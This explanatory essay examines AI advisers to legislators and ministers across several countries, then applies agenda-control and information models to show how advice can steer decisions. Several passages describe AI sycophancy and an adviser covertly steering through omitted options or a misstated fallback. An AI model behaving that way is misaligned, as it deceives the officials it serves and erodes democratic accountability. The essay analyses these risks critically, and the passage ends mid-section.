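# AI advisers to legislators: persuasion, control of the options, and the line between advice and steering

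## What is an AI adviser to a legislator, and where is one already at work?

An AI adviser to a legislator is an artificial intelligence system whose output ministers, members of parliament or their staff use when they decide on policy or law. It may hold an official role, as one does in the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), or be an ordinary chatbot on a minister's laptop. Nearly all such advisers now use a large language model (a model, for short), an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers to requests. An adviser can condense thousands of letters from the public into a page of themes, list ways to pay for a pension, draft a clause, or recommend one option over another. The decision-maker is the minister, legislator or official who receives the advice and is responsible for the decision.

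Legislatures pass laws about AI and also use it in their own work. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of AI* (Bar Siman Tov, 2025) covers both. AI advice belongs to the second category. It matters to a democracy because voters choose their legislators and can remove them, but they neither choose nor see the advisers. An adviser that determines which options a legislator considers, or which facts accompany them, controls part of the decision.

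### How advice reaches a decision-maker

Politicians have always decided on matters they had no time to study. In a typical ministry, an official reads the evidence and writes a short paper with the background, a few options and a recommendation. A senior official edits it, and the minister reads it late in the day, among many others, and picks an option. Party staff advise on how voters and colleagues will react. Lobbyists bring figures and, often, drafted amendments. Members of parliament without a ministry rely on the parliamentary library, committee clerks and an assistant or two.

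Japanese officials write the answers that cabinet members give in parliament, and this work was a major cause of their long hours in fiscal 2024. According to official figures in Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*, 5,121 central government employees worked more than 100 extra hours a month that year, and 7,118 averaged more than 80 over two to six months. Japan treats both levels of overtime as thresholds of risk for death from overwork. At Westminster, written questions from MPs and peers doubled in 2025 compared with 2024, according to The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026), and Commons clerks blamed AI. Departments have to answer those questions, so a tool that saves time for the person asking makes more work for the person replying, who then has a reason to use one too.

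Economists and political scientists describe a politician and her adviser as principal and agent. The principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it. Problems arise when the two want different things and the principal cannot easily tell whose wishes the advice serves. Suppose a transport minister must choose between a bypass and a rail line, and her officials have worked on the bypass for years. They may estimate its costs a little low without lying, and she would need her own engineers to notice. A check that is sure to find the fault is worth making if the chance that the advice misleads her, multiplied by the loss from a wrong choice, exceeds the cost of the check. With a chance of one in twenty and a loss of £10 million, she should be willing to spend up to £500,000, but she lacks the time to do the check.

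The old remedies are to appoint advisers who share the politician's aims, to hear several who disagree, and to dismiss those who turn out to have misled. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), an investigation for the New Statesman, describes an attempt to give ministers a competing source of advice. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that British ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", who held a "monopoly on advice". When Dominic Cummings was chief adviser to the prime minister, he wanted a new data science team in Downing Street to inform ministers directly, so that they could use data to disprove what a department's top official claimed. An AI adviser also offers a second opinion independent of the ministry, at a far lower price.

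It also weakens the remedies. The threat of dismissal has no effect on a model. Its leanings come from the company that trained it, whoever configured it and the wording of the question, so several agents the minister has never met shape a single answer. Human advisers who put similar questions to similar models will also tend to agree. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an interim study by a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, warns that officials may mistake this convergence for consensus.

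### The basic terms

Three terms describe ways an adviser can influence a decision. *Agenda control* is power over an outcome that comes from choosing which options are considered, and in what order. For example, a parent who asks a child "bath first or story first?" leaves out the option of staying up. *Framing* is presenting the same facts or options in words that make one choice more attractive. Yoghurt, for instance, sells better as 90 per cent fat-free than as 10 per cent fat. *Selective information* consists of true statements chosen so that together they favour one choice, as when an estate agent mentions the garden and the quiet street but not the damp.

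As a working definition, *steering* means influencing a decision in a way that the decision-maker does not see or cannot easily check. A navigation app steers a driver if it presents a slower route as the fastest because a restaurant on the way has paid to have drivers sent past it. A passenger who says "let's go that way, I'm hungry" is only trying to persuade the driver.

Other terms concern the person who receives the advice. *Automation bias* is following a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A driver makes the first kind of error by following an app's directions past a warning sign and onto a closed road. A writer makes the second by missing "form" typed for "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. *Selective adherence* is following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. For example,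 a man who wants a particular car quotes a magazine's praise for it and forgets the same magazine's warning about the gearbox.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to give users the answers they appear to want. Someone who pastes in a poem and says she is proud of it will probably get a warmer review than someone who pastes in the same poem without comment. AlgorithmWatch notes that an answer can shift towards a user's preference even when the user hasn't stated it. Sycophancy and selective adherence are a problem together because the first produces the advice that the second makes people accept. The usual safeguard against these problems is *human oversight*, a rule that a person must review a system's output and may reject it. For example, a bank clerk may have to confirm before a computer can freeze a customer's card.

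### Finding and summarising

Governments and parliaments already use AI, in some cases closer to the final decision than in others. Most of the countries with documented cases are democracies: the United Kingdom, Italy, Brazil, Japan, Sweden, New Zealand, Estonia, Germany and the United States. Kazakhstan and the UAE also have documented cases. Kazakhstan holds elections, but no opposition has ever won power there, and scholars do not usually count it as a democracy. The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies whose people do not elect the government.

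The tools furthest from the decision sort and condense information. In 2025, British officials had more than 50,000 responses to review as evidence for an overhaul of the water sector. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that, according to the government, an in-house tool called Consult sorted the responses into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours on checks. The government estimates that the tool could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year across all departments.

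Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is about a second and a half each, so the experts must have checked the themes, or a sample, rather than every response. That may be good enough, but an argument that the tool put under the wrong heading, or under none, had little chance of being recovered. The government's figures measure time and money, not whether the themes changed anything in the reform. Stokel-Walker argues that once officials rely on such a tool for consequential decisions, its method of filtering becomes part of how they decide.

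Redbox, another British in-house system, was a chatbot for civil servants that could summarise documents and format the summary as a cabinet note. AlgorithmWatch records more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. That is about five messages per user per week, which suggests occasional help, and their effect on decisions is unknown. By October the government was winding Redbox down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments.

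A third British use was much closer to government decisions. Dunn reports that the Treasury used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in its June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years. He concludes that foreign-made software now helps decide what the country spends on schools and hospitals. This goes further than his evidence, since he names no bid that the analysis raised or cut. Still, small choices of emphasis in a summary of rival bids could change where a great deal of money goes, and outsiders cannot see those choices.

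Stokel-Walker briefly describes similar tools in several parliaments. The Italian Senate uses one to group similar amendments, spot overlaps and flag possible filibusters, so that staff can compare the substance faster than by hand. Italy's lower house backs GENAI4LEX-B, a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is adding an internal chat service and easier staff access to commercial models to Ulysses, its program for analysing and classifying legislative material. These tools all save labour, but the Italian filibuster flag also involves a political judgement about whether many amendments amount to obstruction or thorough opposition, and staff see the flag before they have read the amendments. Stokel-Walker does not identify any vote or amendment that came out differently because of these tools.

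### Speaking to parliament

Japan is testing AI that helps draft text politicians deliver as their own. Its digital minister announced in April 2026 that the government would use AI to help draft answers to parliamentary questions. The Digital Agency has since begun testing an application for this on Gennai, a platform open to about 180,000 government employees. According to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials' parliamentary responses*, which relays a story in The Japan Times, an official enters a lawmaker's question, and the system picks out the main points, draws on earlier government answers and debate transcripts, and produces several drafts within minutes. It can also predict follow-up questions.

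The official can choose a style, such as one that explains the direction of a policy or one for "political judgment" that takes political considerations into account. The agency stresses that officials still settle the policy and approve every answer. But a minister's answer in parliament commits the government, and drafts built from earlier answers will tend to repeat the government's existing position, even when it should be reconsidered. The trial should show whether this happens. The agency plans to assess it during the current parliamentary session, before a full launch in the next regular session.

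In Sweden and Britain the use is informal, and researchers had to infer it from the prose. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) took 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, before the public had chatbots. They had models summarise each text and write a new one from the summary. They trained a classifier on these pairs to tell human from machine prose, then ran it on later documents. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, the classifier marked 6.5 per cent of Swedish motions in the 2025–26 session as written with AI assistance and found at least one such paragraph in 9.4 per cent, up from 0.1 and 1.7 per cent three years earlier. No motion disclosed the use of AI.

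For Westminster, Edinburgh Napier University reports a rise from around 3.5 per cent of texts in 2022 to around 15 per cent in 2026. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so much of the first figure is probably false alarms, and the rise is better evidence than the level. Both universities speak of British "motions", but the study used written statements, which at Westminster are mainly ministers' announcements. The British figure therefore reflects government departments more than backbenchers. In either country, a classifier of this kind detects only wording, so it cannot distinguish a member who had her own proposal polished from one who asked a chatbot what to propose.

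### Drafting law

In April 2025 the UAE announced that it would use AI to help write its laws. According to *AI-Generated Law* (Schneier, 2025), a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would regularly suggest updates to the law and speed up legislation by as much as 70 per cent. The press called the plan a world first, which amused some British officials. One of them told Dunn that an act of parliament already contained text written by a large language model, and that they had decided not to say so in public.

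Dunn names neither the official nor the act, so outsiders cannot check the claim or judge how much it matters. His description would fit a model that tidied a definition as well as one that chose who qualifies for a benefit. The office that drafts the government's bills is separate from the House of Commons office that helps individual members with theirs. Staff in the Commons office have access to Copilot, but the House keeps no record of whether or when they use it, according to an official answer published in April 2026 and reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026). The Commons therefore could not say how much model-written text it has considered in members' own bills.

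Kazakhstan has been far more open. Its parliament, the Qurultay, has built a platform called AI-Quryltai, with a legal model that draws on more than 800,000 legal acts. *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*, by the Kazakh news agency Qazinform, describes the process. The platform assessed children's safety online using citizens' complaints, expert concerns and foreign practice, and the drafters received its assessment. The legal model then helped write the text and look for inconsistencies with existing law. The result was a draft law on the digital and information safety of children, with more than 120 amendments.

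Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, a deputy who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, says that AI does not determine the substance of public policy. Dinara Zakiyeva, a deputy speaker and co-author of the bill, says that the platform helped the drafters develop a set of measures, including parental controls on all platforms and a duty to verify and label apps and games. Those measures are the substance of the bill, so her account gives the platform a larger role than Smyshlyayeva's does. It is the clearest claim of influence in any of the drafting cases, and it comes from a decision-maker describing her own bill. But she is also presenting a national showpiece, which gives her reasons to overstate the platform's contribution. The system is still in pilot testing.

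Elsewhere, AI's role in drafting is narrower or still only a possibility. Stokel-Walker reports that New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which writes the country's laws, tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch found a speech in which Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he had tried a tool on the government's "active pension" bill and was astonished by what it offered, down to the wording. He did not identify the tool or say whether any of the wording survived.

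In Estonia, by contrast, a member of the public built the tool, an AI error-finder. It flagged a flaw in gambling legislation that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider such tools for checking bills. This benefit is the easiest in the collection to verify, because anyone can read the clause and see whether the flaw is there, whereas a policy recommendation can't be checked that way.

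In the United States, the documented plan concerns regulations, which are written by departments and have the force of law. Stokel-Walker, citing ProPublica, reports that the federal government plans to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, and that a Department of Transportation attorney said this would include drafting the supporting text for new rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the department didn't follow the required procedure. A lawsuit over a rule could force a department to explain publicly how it reached its reasons, which no parliament in these examples has had to do.

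### Suggesting ideas

A decision-maker can ask a chatbot what to think about without a project, budget or platform. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He speaks his unsorted ideas into the chatbot, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks about the reply, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts, it replied that he had not used AI chatbots as minister.

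Both statements can be true only if a minister's thinking about his field counts as private. British ministers have made a similar distinction. Tech.eu reports, citing a freedom of information reply, that neither the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, nor the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, though both use AI outside work. Narayan's use outside work has included what he calls core research. In a small batch of released prompts, Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, asked ChatGPT why small and medium businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI.

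Kyle's question was probably harmless, but it shows how an adviser can matter at this stage. If the answer lists five reasons for slow adoption, the minister has five things the government might act on, and he will consider a sixth only if he learns or thinks of it some other way. None of these ministers has pointed to a decision that a chatbot changed. They may not know of one, since people seldom remember where an idea came from after working on it for a week.

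### A seat in the cabinet

The UAE has gone furthest in giving AI a formal advisory role. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the prime minister said a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* adds that the system has also been an advisory member of the boards of all federal bodies since that month.

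Later announcements describe the system's structure in detail but give little information about its advice. At the opening of its new season in 2026, the UAE cabinet approved a Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised advisers built on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of several steps with little prompting. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, when a policy or law comes before the cabinet, the advisers assess its financial, economic, social and environmental impact, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and present recommendations drawn from "an approved set of inputs and sources". Whoever approves that set has considerable influence over the advice ministers receive.

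The same meeting approved a second system, supported by the first, for issuing cabinet decisions. The announcement says the system is meant to provide continuity and speed, but does not explain what ministers would still do. It also lists dozens of approvals, from rules on driverless vehicles to an ecotourism policy, and credits none of them to AI advice, which is unsurprising on the day of a launch. However, the cabinet's first AI member had been in place for months by then, and the government had not named any decision that the AI had changed.

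The technical base was evidently still being built. *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reported on 13 October that projects in regulatory intelligence were under development. The council, which sends the cabinet recommendations on policy and legislation, also discussed proposed tax laws at that session. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reported that on 25 November the cabinet approved FedAI, the national platform for building and running such systems, and a target of cutting the time needed to develop strategies by at least half.

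Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, has its own version. Its Executive Council met with an agentic AI platform for the first time in September 2026, and The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) described AI tools as having "shaped discussion on key public programmes". "Shaped" could mean that the platform put figures on a screen or that it changed the members' minds. The Emirati cases show that a government can build AI advice into its formal procedure. They are less informative about accountability, because no electorate there can punish a minister who followed bad advice.

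### The tariff formula

In all these cases somebody has admitted or measured the use of AI, but its effect on the decision is unknown. In the most famous alleged case, the decision is public and the use of AI is a guess. On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on goods from most of the world, with a separate rate for each country. Within a day observers had worked out where the numbers came from. Confino (2025), in *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated*, explains that the formula divides the US trade deficit with a country by that country's exports to the United States. The administration then halved the result to get what it called a discounted rate. For one country on the list, the United States imported goods worth $12.7 billion and exported $321.6 million, a deficit of about $12.4 billion. Dividing the deficit by the imports gives 97 per cent, and halving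 that gives a tariff of about 49 per cent.

The rule measures a trade imbalance, not the tariffs the other country charges. It hit some very poor countries hard because they sell to the United States and can afford to buy little back. Social media users then noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave a version of the same formula when asked for an easy way to even out trade deficits. Dawn reports that the technology site The Verge tried it too. The trade magazine Computing got the calculation from ChatGPT and printed its prompt in *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations*. Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols* (2025) called AI the "best guess so far" for the formula's origin.

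The White House disputed this reading of its numbers and published a formula, which a commentator quoted in Fortune reduced to the same quotient. We therefore know what the formula was, but not whether a person or an AI came up with it.

How much the match proves depends on how likely the White House was to arrive at this rule with a chatbot's help and how likely it was to do so without one. Suppose a chatbot returns the rule nine times in ten, and an official who must produce a rate for every country by tomorrow would come up with it six times in ten. The match then raises the odds that someone used a chatbot by only half. If the official would have come up with it one time in a hundred, the match multiplies those odds by 90. The tests with chatbots are evidence only about the first probability. Nobody has measured the second, but there is reason to think it is far from small, because the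 rule only requires dividing one published figure by another for each country. The president's staff could also read the kind of human writing about trade that models learn from.

The tests also have weaknesses. People ran them after the announcement, when they knew which answer they were looking for, and worded their questions to fit it. Computing, for example, mentioned the trade deficit in its prompt and asked for a specific calculation. A chatbot that could search the web might also have found the formula in that week's news.

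AlgorithmWatch opens its study with this episode and calls it "admittedly unprovable". A dated prompt, an early draft or a witness could settle whether the formula came from a chatbot. The study adds that the chatbots, when asked, warned that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried risks. Even proof that a chatbot supplied it would therefore leave open how to divide responsibility between the system that offered the shortcut and the people who took it and ignored the warning. The tariffs are also an easy case, because they included a table of numbers that outsiders could analyze. When Wildberger asks for two or three more ideas and adopts one, nothing in the resulting policy will show whether the idea was his own.

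## How can the choice of options decide a vote?

Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision, explains why agenda control can be powerful. The person who draws up the list of options can sometimes settle the result without voting or changing anyone's mind.

### A committee of three

Suppose the three members of a transport committee must choose between a bypass (A), a rail line (B) and more buses (C). Ann ranks them A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on two options at a time, A beats B with the votes of Ann and Cleo, B beats C with the votes of Ann and Ben, and C beats A with the votes of Ben and Cleo. Each member has a consistent ranking, but every option loses to one of the others, a pattern theorists call a voting cycle.

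A committee can choose among three options in two stages. It votes between two of them, then between the winner and the third. If members vote for the option they prefer at each stage, the one that enters last always wins.

| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Winner | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C | B |
| B against C | B | B against A | A | C |
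| A against C | C | C against B | B | A |

A chair who wants buses therefore brings them up last. She can also leave an option off the list. The committee chooses A if she leaves out C, B if she leaves out A, and C if she leaves out B.

Ann can defeat the chair's plan for buses by voting for B in the first vote, although she prefers A. If A survives that vote, it will lose to C, the option she likes least, whereas B will beat C. The last column of the table gives the results when all three members reason this way. A chair who expects them to do so can still get whatever she wants by changing the order. To get buses, she brings up the bypass last. Omitting an option is harder to counter, because when only two remain, nobody gains by voting against her own preference. The members' only remedy is to put the missing option back.

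Members' foresight matters more when the list of options is longer. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a paper in the American Political Science Review, earlier theorists held that a chair has near-dictatorial influence over members who vote sincerely and much less over members who vote strategically. But they considered only agendas like the one in the table, where options enter one at a time and the winner stays on. Congress often uses other kinds, and in the paper's analysis, a chair who can also choose from these has more influence, even over strategic voters.

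The chair can also build an agenda by grouping the options. She can ask first whether the committee wants the bypass or "one of the public transport schemes". Members who look ahead know that rail would beat buses, so they are choosing between the bypass and rail, and the bypass wins. If she instead puts rail against "one of the road schemes", meaning the bypass or the buses, rail wins. If she puts buses against "one of the construction projects", buses win. All three groupings are natural, and any of them could be the headings of an options paper. William Riker, a political scientist, coined the word "heresthetic" for arranging choices to win without persuading anyone.

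### When cycles arise

Rankings like the committee's are unlikely when the options lie along a single line, such as how much to spend. If each member has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they lie from it in either direction, no cycle can arise, and the favourite of the median (middle) member beats every other amount. Duncan Black published this theorem in 1948. Miller (2014) explains it in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* and shows why cycles can arise when a choice has two or more dimensions.

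Most laws have several dimensions. A pension reform, for example, sets an age, a rate and a tax. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey treated each member as having an ideal point in a space of possible laws and preferring whatever lies closer to it. Unless the members' ideal points balance almost perfectly around one member's ideal point, majority cycles run through the entire space. An agenda setter who knows everyone's preferences, and can count on everyone to vote by them each time, could then lead the members from any starting point to any other through a series of majority votes.

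Three years later, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) made much weaker assumptions. Members' preferences must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the law makes only a tiny difference to them, and no two members' preferences may coincide locally. McKelvey adds that agendas can then lead to virtually any law, including one that every member likes less than some available alternative.

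A series of majority votes can leave every member worse off. In one budget example, three members each care only about the grant to their own district, and each district now receives £30 million. The chair proposes £40 million for each of the first two districts and nothing for the third, and the first two members agree. She then proposes £50 million, nothing and £5 million, which the first and third members prefer. Next she proposes nothing, £5 million and £9 million, which the second and third prefer. Finally she proposes £10 million for each district, and all three vote for it. Each district ends up with £20 million less than it had at the start.

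Miller thinks the popular conclusion that "anything can happen" is exaggerated. His argument uses median lines, which divide the members' ideal points so that no more than half lie on either side. The smallest circle that touches every median line is called the yolk, and a single vote can move the outcome farther from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 1 and the chair wants a law 20 units from the centre, she needs at least ten votes, and the proposals must jump back and forth across the space, which members would probably notice. Feld, Grofman and Miller use the same construction to show that steering votes towards the centre is much easier than steering them away from it.

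The theorem is a weak guide to what an adviser could achieve in a parliament, because few advisers get ten votes in a row on proposals of their choosing, and fewer know exactly what every member wants. But it still shows that a majority often has no single preferred version of a complicated law, so whoever arranges the options can influence which version passes.

### The flying club

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Michael Levine and Charles Plott describe a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to choose its fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

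Such a meeting needs an agenda. With 300 possible fleets, even a knockout in which each winner faces the next fleet would take 299 votes. Someone has to break the decision into a few questions, perhaps how many aircraft to keep and then what type, and the order of those questions can exclude fleets that would have beaten the eventual winner.

Levine and Plott also ran several series of experiments on committees. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda appears to be enough by itself to control a group's decision, but they did not yet know the limits of that range. Their 1977 and 1978 articles on this research both grew out of one working paper, Levine and Plott (1975), so the two articles count as a single body of evidence.

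A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), narrows the claim. It treats the effect as well established for experiments that severely restricted conversation among committee members, and as uncertain elsewhere. The restriction matters because if Ann and Ben can talk, they can agree to support rail in both rounds. Legislators talk to one another constantly, and none of these studies tested legislators. But a minister who works through a list alone with a chatbot has no colleague there to suggest a different list.

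### Take it or leave it

An adviser does not need a long agenda if the decision-makers can only accept or reject a single proposal. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much a proposer can extract in that situation. They considered officials such as school superintendents, who put a budget to local voters and want it to be as large as possible. They assumed that the proposer knows what the voters want, that nobody else may offer an alternative, and that if the voters reject the budget, they get a fallback already set by law.

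Let *m* be the median member's ideal figure, *q* the fallback and *x* the proposal. If she minds a shortfall exactly as much as an excess of the same size, she accepts *x* whenever it lies no further from her ideal than the fallback does:

|*x* − *m*| ≤ |*q* − *m*|

When the status quo lies below her ideal, the largest figure that meets this condition is 2*m* − *q*. Suppose she wants 50, the status quo is 30, and the proposer wants 100. The status quo is 20 away from her ideal, so she accepts anything up to 70. Every member who wants more than 50 also prefers 70 to 30, so she and they make a majority. If the status quo is 10, it is 40 away from her ideal, and the proposer can get 90. If the status quo is 50 or higher, he can gain nothing, because no larger figure will win a majority.

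The figures of 70 and 90 depend on the median member disliking overspending and underspending equally. If she disliked overspending more, she might accept no more than 60. The figures also depend on counting her as a yes when she is indifferent, as Romer and Rosenthal do, though a proposer could win her over by asking for slightly less. Even without these assumptions, when the fallback is below what the median member wants, lowering it never reduces the budget a proposer can get passed, and usually increases it.

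In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge and asks three voters to approve the cost. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will accept, even though on an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a sum that all three would rather reduce. The voter whose support the department needs also changes with the condition of the old bridge, and is not always the one in the middle.

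School budget votes in Oregon later provided a test with real money. Before 1987, school districts whose voters rejected a budget often fell back to very low spending or none at all. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the safety net sharply limited proposers' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is good evidence for the model's central mechanism, because proposers' power changed in the direction the model predicts when the law changed the fallback. However, the voters in these local elections had no staff to work out alternatives for them.

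In the model, everyone knows what will happen if a proposal is rejected. A minister, however, may learn this from the same briefing that recommends accepting it. Suppose the true fallback is 30, but an AI adviser describes the consequences of doing nothing as though it were 10. A proposal of 90 then looks acceptable to a minister who wants 50, because 90 and 10 are equally far from her ideal. If she accepts it, she has followed the model's decision rule but ends up 40 away from her ideal, whereas refusing would have left her 20 away.

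### Amendments and committees

In this model, the proposer has power only if no one else can make a proposal. If any member may move an amendment, someone who wants 50 can propose 50, which beats 70 and every other figure. An adviser's recommendation of 70 is therefore only a suggestion in a parliament that allows open amendments.

Procedural rules can also prevent cycles. Kenneth Shepsle's theory of "structure-induced equilibrium", which Miller summarises, attributes stable outcomes to the rules that govern a legislature's votes. If members settle the pension age and the pension rate separately, the median position wins on each question. Another package that changed both at once could still beat the result, but a rule that confines each amendment to one subject keeps that package from coming to a vote. Miller also notes that the outcome depends on how the issues are divided. Members who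 vote on the total cost of pensions and then on the balance between old and young may pass a different law than members who vote on age and rate. Whoever divides the bill into questions therefore has some control over the resulting law, even under fair rules.

In the United States Congress, committees examine bills before the full chamber votes. Observers often attribute their power to their rights to block changes and to propose them. Shepsle and Weingast (1986), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argue that these rights are not enough, since the full chamber could amend a committee's proposal until little of it remained. They trace the committees' power to the conference committee, which negotiates a common text after the two chambers pass different versions of a bill. Members of the committee that wrote the original bill dominate their chamber's delegation to the conference,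 and both chambers must then accept or reject the common text without amending it.

Using the earlier figures, suppose a committee proposes 70 and the full chamber amends it to 50. If the conference can restore 70 with the other chamber's agreement, members must choose between 70 and the status quo of 30, and the median member has no reason to refuse 70. Shepsle and Weingast point out that members who expect this may not bother to amend the bill. The right to amend protects a legislature only if it lasts until the final text. Advice that arrives an hour before the vote has some of the same effect as a conference report because nobody has time to write an alternative, although no rule forbids one.

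### An adviser with no right to propose

An AI adviser cannot propose a motion or close a debate, so it affects the outcome only through the people who can. Much of the theory of cycles does not apply when one person decides. A minister with a consistent ranking will find her favourite on a list in any order, as long as she reads to the end. Leaving out options still harms her, and so does a bad fallback. If she wants 50 and her briefing paper offers only 30 and 70, she is in the same position as Romer and Rosenthal's median voter.

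The difference is that no rule stops her from writing in 50, only the effort of thinking of it and working out whether it is feasible. Romer and Rosenthal call obstacles to rival proposals "barriers to entry", the economists' term for whatever keeps competitors out of a market. A busy minister's lack of time and knowledge is such a barrier. Suppose a minister working alone has a 5 per cent chance of noticing that a particular option is missing. If 20 committee members each have the same chance, read the same list and think independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 64 per cent, though it falls if they all consult the same model.

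If an option is left out and nobody adds it back, it leaves no trace in the record, unlike an amendment that loses a vote. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two American political scientists, argued in 1962 that scholars who studied only open decisions were missing the power to keep awkward questions from coming up for decision. An AI adviser can also keep an option from being considered, perhaps without anyone intending it. It may leave the option out because its training text seldom mentions it, or because of how the user phrased the question.

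A question often excludes options by how it defines the problem. Peter Kyle's question to ChatGPT, for example, treated small firms' slow adoption of AI as something to explain. Answers to such a question are more likely to suggest ways to speed up adoption than to consider whether the firms are right to wait. The political scientist Carol Bacchi built a method of analysis around this point, called "What's the Problem Represented to be?", in which an analyst works backwards from a policy to the problem it takes for granted.

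In May 2026 Bacchi asked ChatGPT to apply her method to a Chinese reform that reorganises schooling around core competencies. It gave two interpretations and called both plausible. The reform could be a way of governing students, teachers and schools, or an attempt to reconcile Chinese traditions with international practice and dissatisfaction with rote learning. When Bacchi asked whether this ignored the politics, ChatGPT agreed that it did and gave a more political analysis, which no longer treated the reform as a neutral correction to exam-centred schooling.

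This was one scholar's conversation about one policy, and her follow-up question was leading, so the change may have reflected sycophancy as much as better analysis. In either case, the chatbot's definition of the problem depended on the prompt. Bacchi concludes that users need to know the literature and the competing views before they can ask the question that changes the answer. A minister who consults a chatbot because she is new to a subject is unlikely to have that knowledge.

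An adviser can also change a result by adding an option that has no chance of winning. If Ann, Ben and Cleo are choosing only between the bypass and the rail line, the bypass wins. An adviser who prefers rail suggests that they also consider buses, and that they vote between buses and the bypass first. If the members do not look ahead, buses beat the bypass and then lose to rail. The suggestion sounds helpful because it gives the committee more choice, but it removes the one option that could defeat rail.

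Adding an option that a minister would never choose does not change her decision if she decides alone and has firm preferences, because she still ranks the other options the same way. If her preferences are less firm, she may judge each option by comparison with the others. An adviser who lists spending of 30, 70 and 100 makes 70 look moderate, and she may choose it for that reason. On a short list, 100 also takes a place that could have gone to 50. This harms even a minister with firm preferences if she would have chosen 50 but does not think of it herself.

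Defaults also work because changing them takes effort. A default is what happens unless somebody acts, and a finished draft can become one. Suppose a member wants a figure of 50 in a clause, and rewriting the clause is as much trouble to her as accepting a figure that is off by 15. She will keep any draft between 35 and 65, although she is free to change it. Users of Kazakhstan's AI-Quryltai platform and of Japan's application for parliamentary answers likewise start from text they can keep. AI can weaken a default too, by making rewriting easier. If a chatbot reduces the trouble to the equivalent of being off by 5, she will keep only drafts between 45 and 55.

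Bacchi's experiment was about interpreting an existing policy, so it does not show which policies a model would leave off a list. Researchers could measure this by giving a model the same brief many times in different words and comparing its answers with a list that specialists from rival parties had written beforehand. The worrying omissions would be options that the specialists named but the model almost never mentioned. The researchers would then have to show the model's lists to legislators or their staff and count how many add the missing options, since an omission that the reader corrects does not affect the vote.

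## How can accurate but selective information steer a decision?

A briefing can list every option and still favour one through selective information. Since around 1980, economists have studied this with models of an adviser who has information, or can get it, and a decision-maker who must act on what the adviser passes on. Most of these models assume that the decision-maker is fully rational, so any influence the adviser has does not come from the decision-maker's carelessness.

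### What silence gives away

An adviser who favours a scheme to cut truancy might show a minister the results from only seven of the ten towns that tried it. If the minister knows there were ten trials, she should assume that the other three went badly. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) applied this reasoning to a salesman on commission who can hold back data about his product but cannot misstate it.

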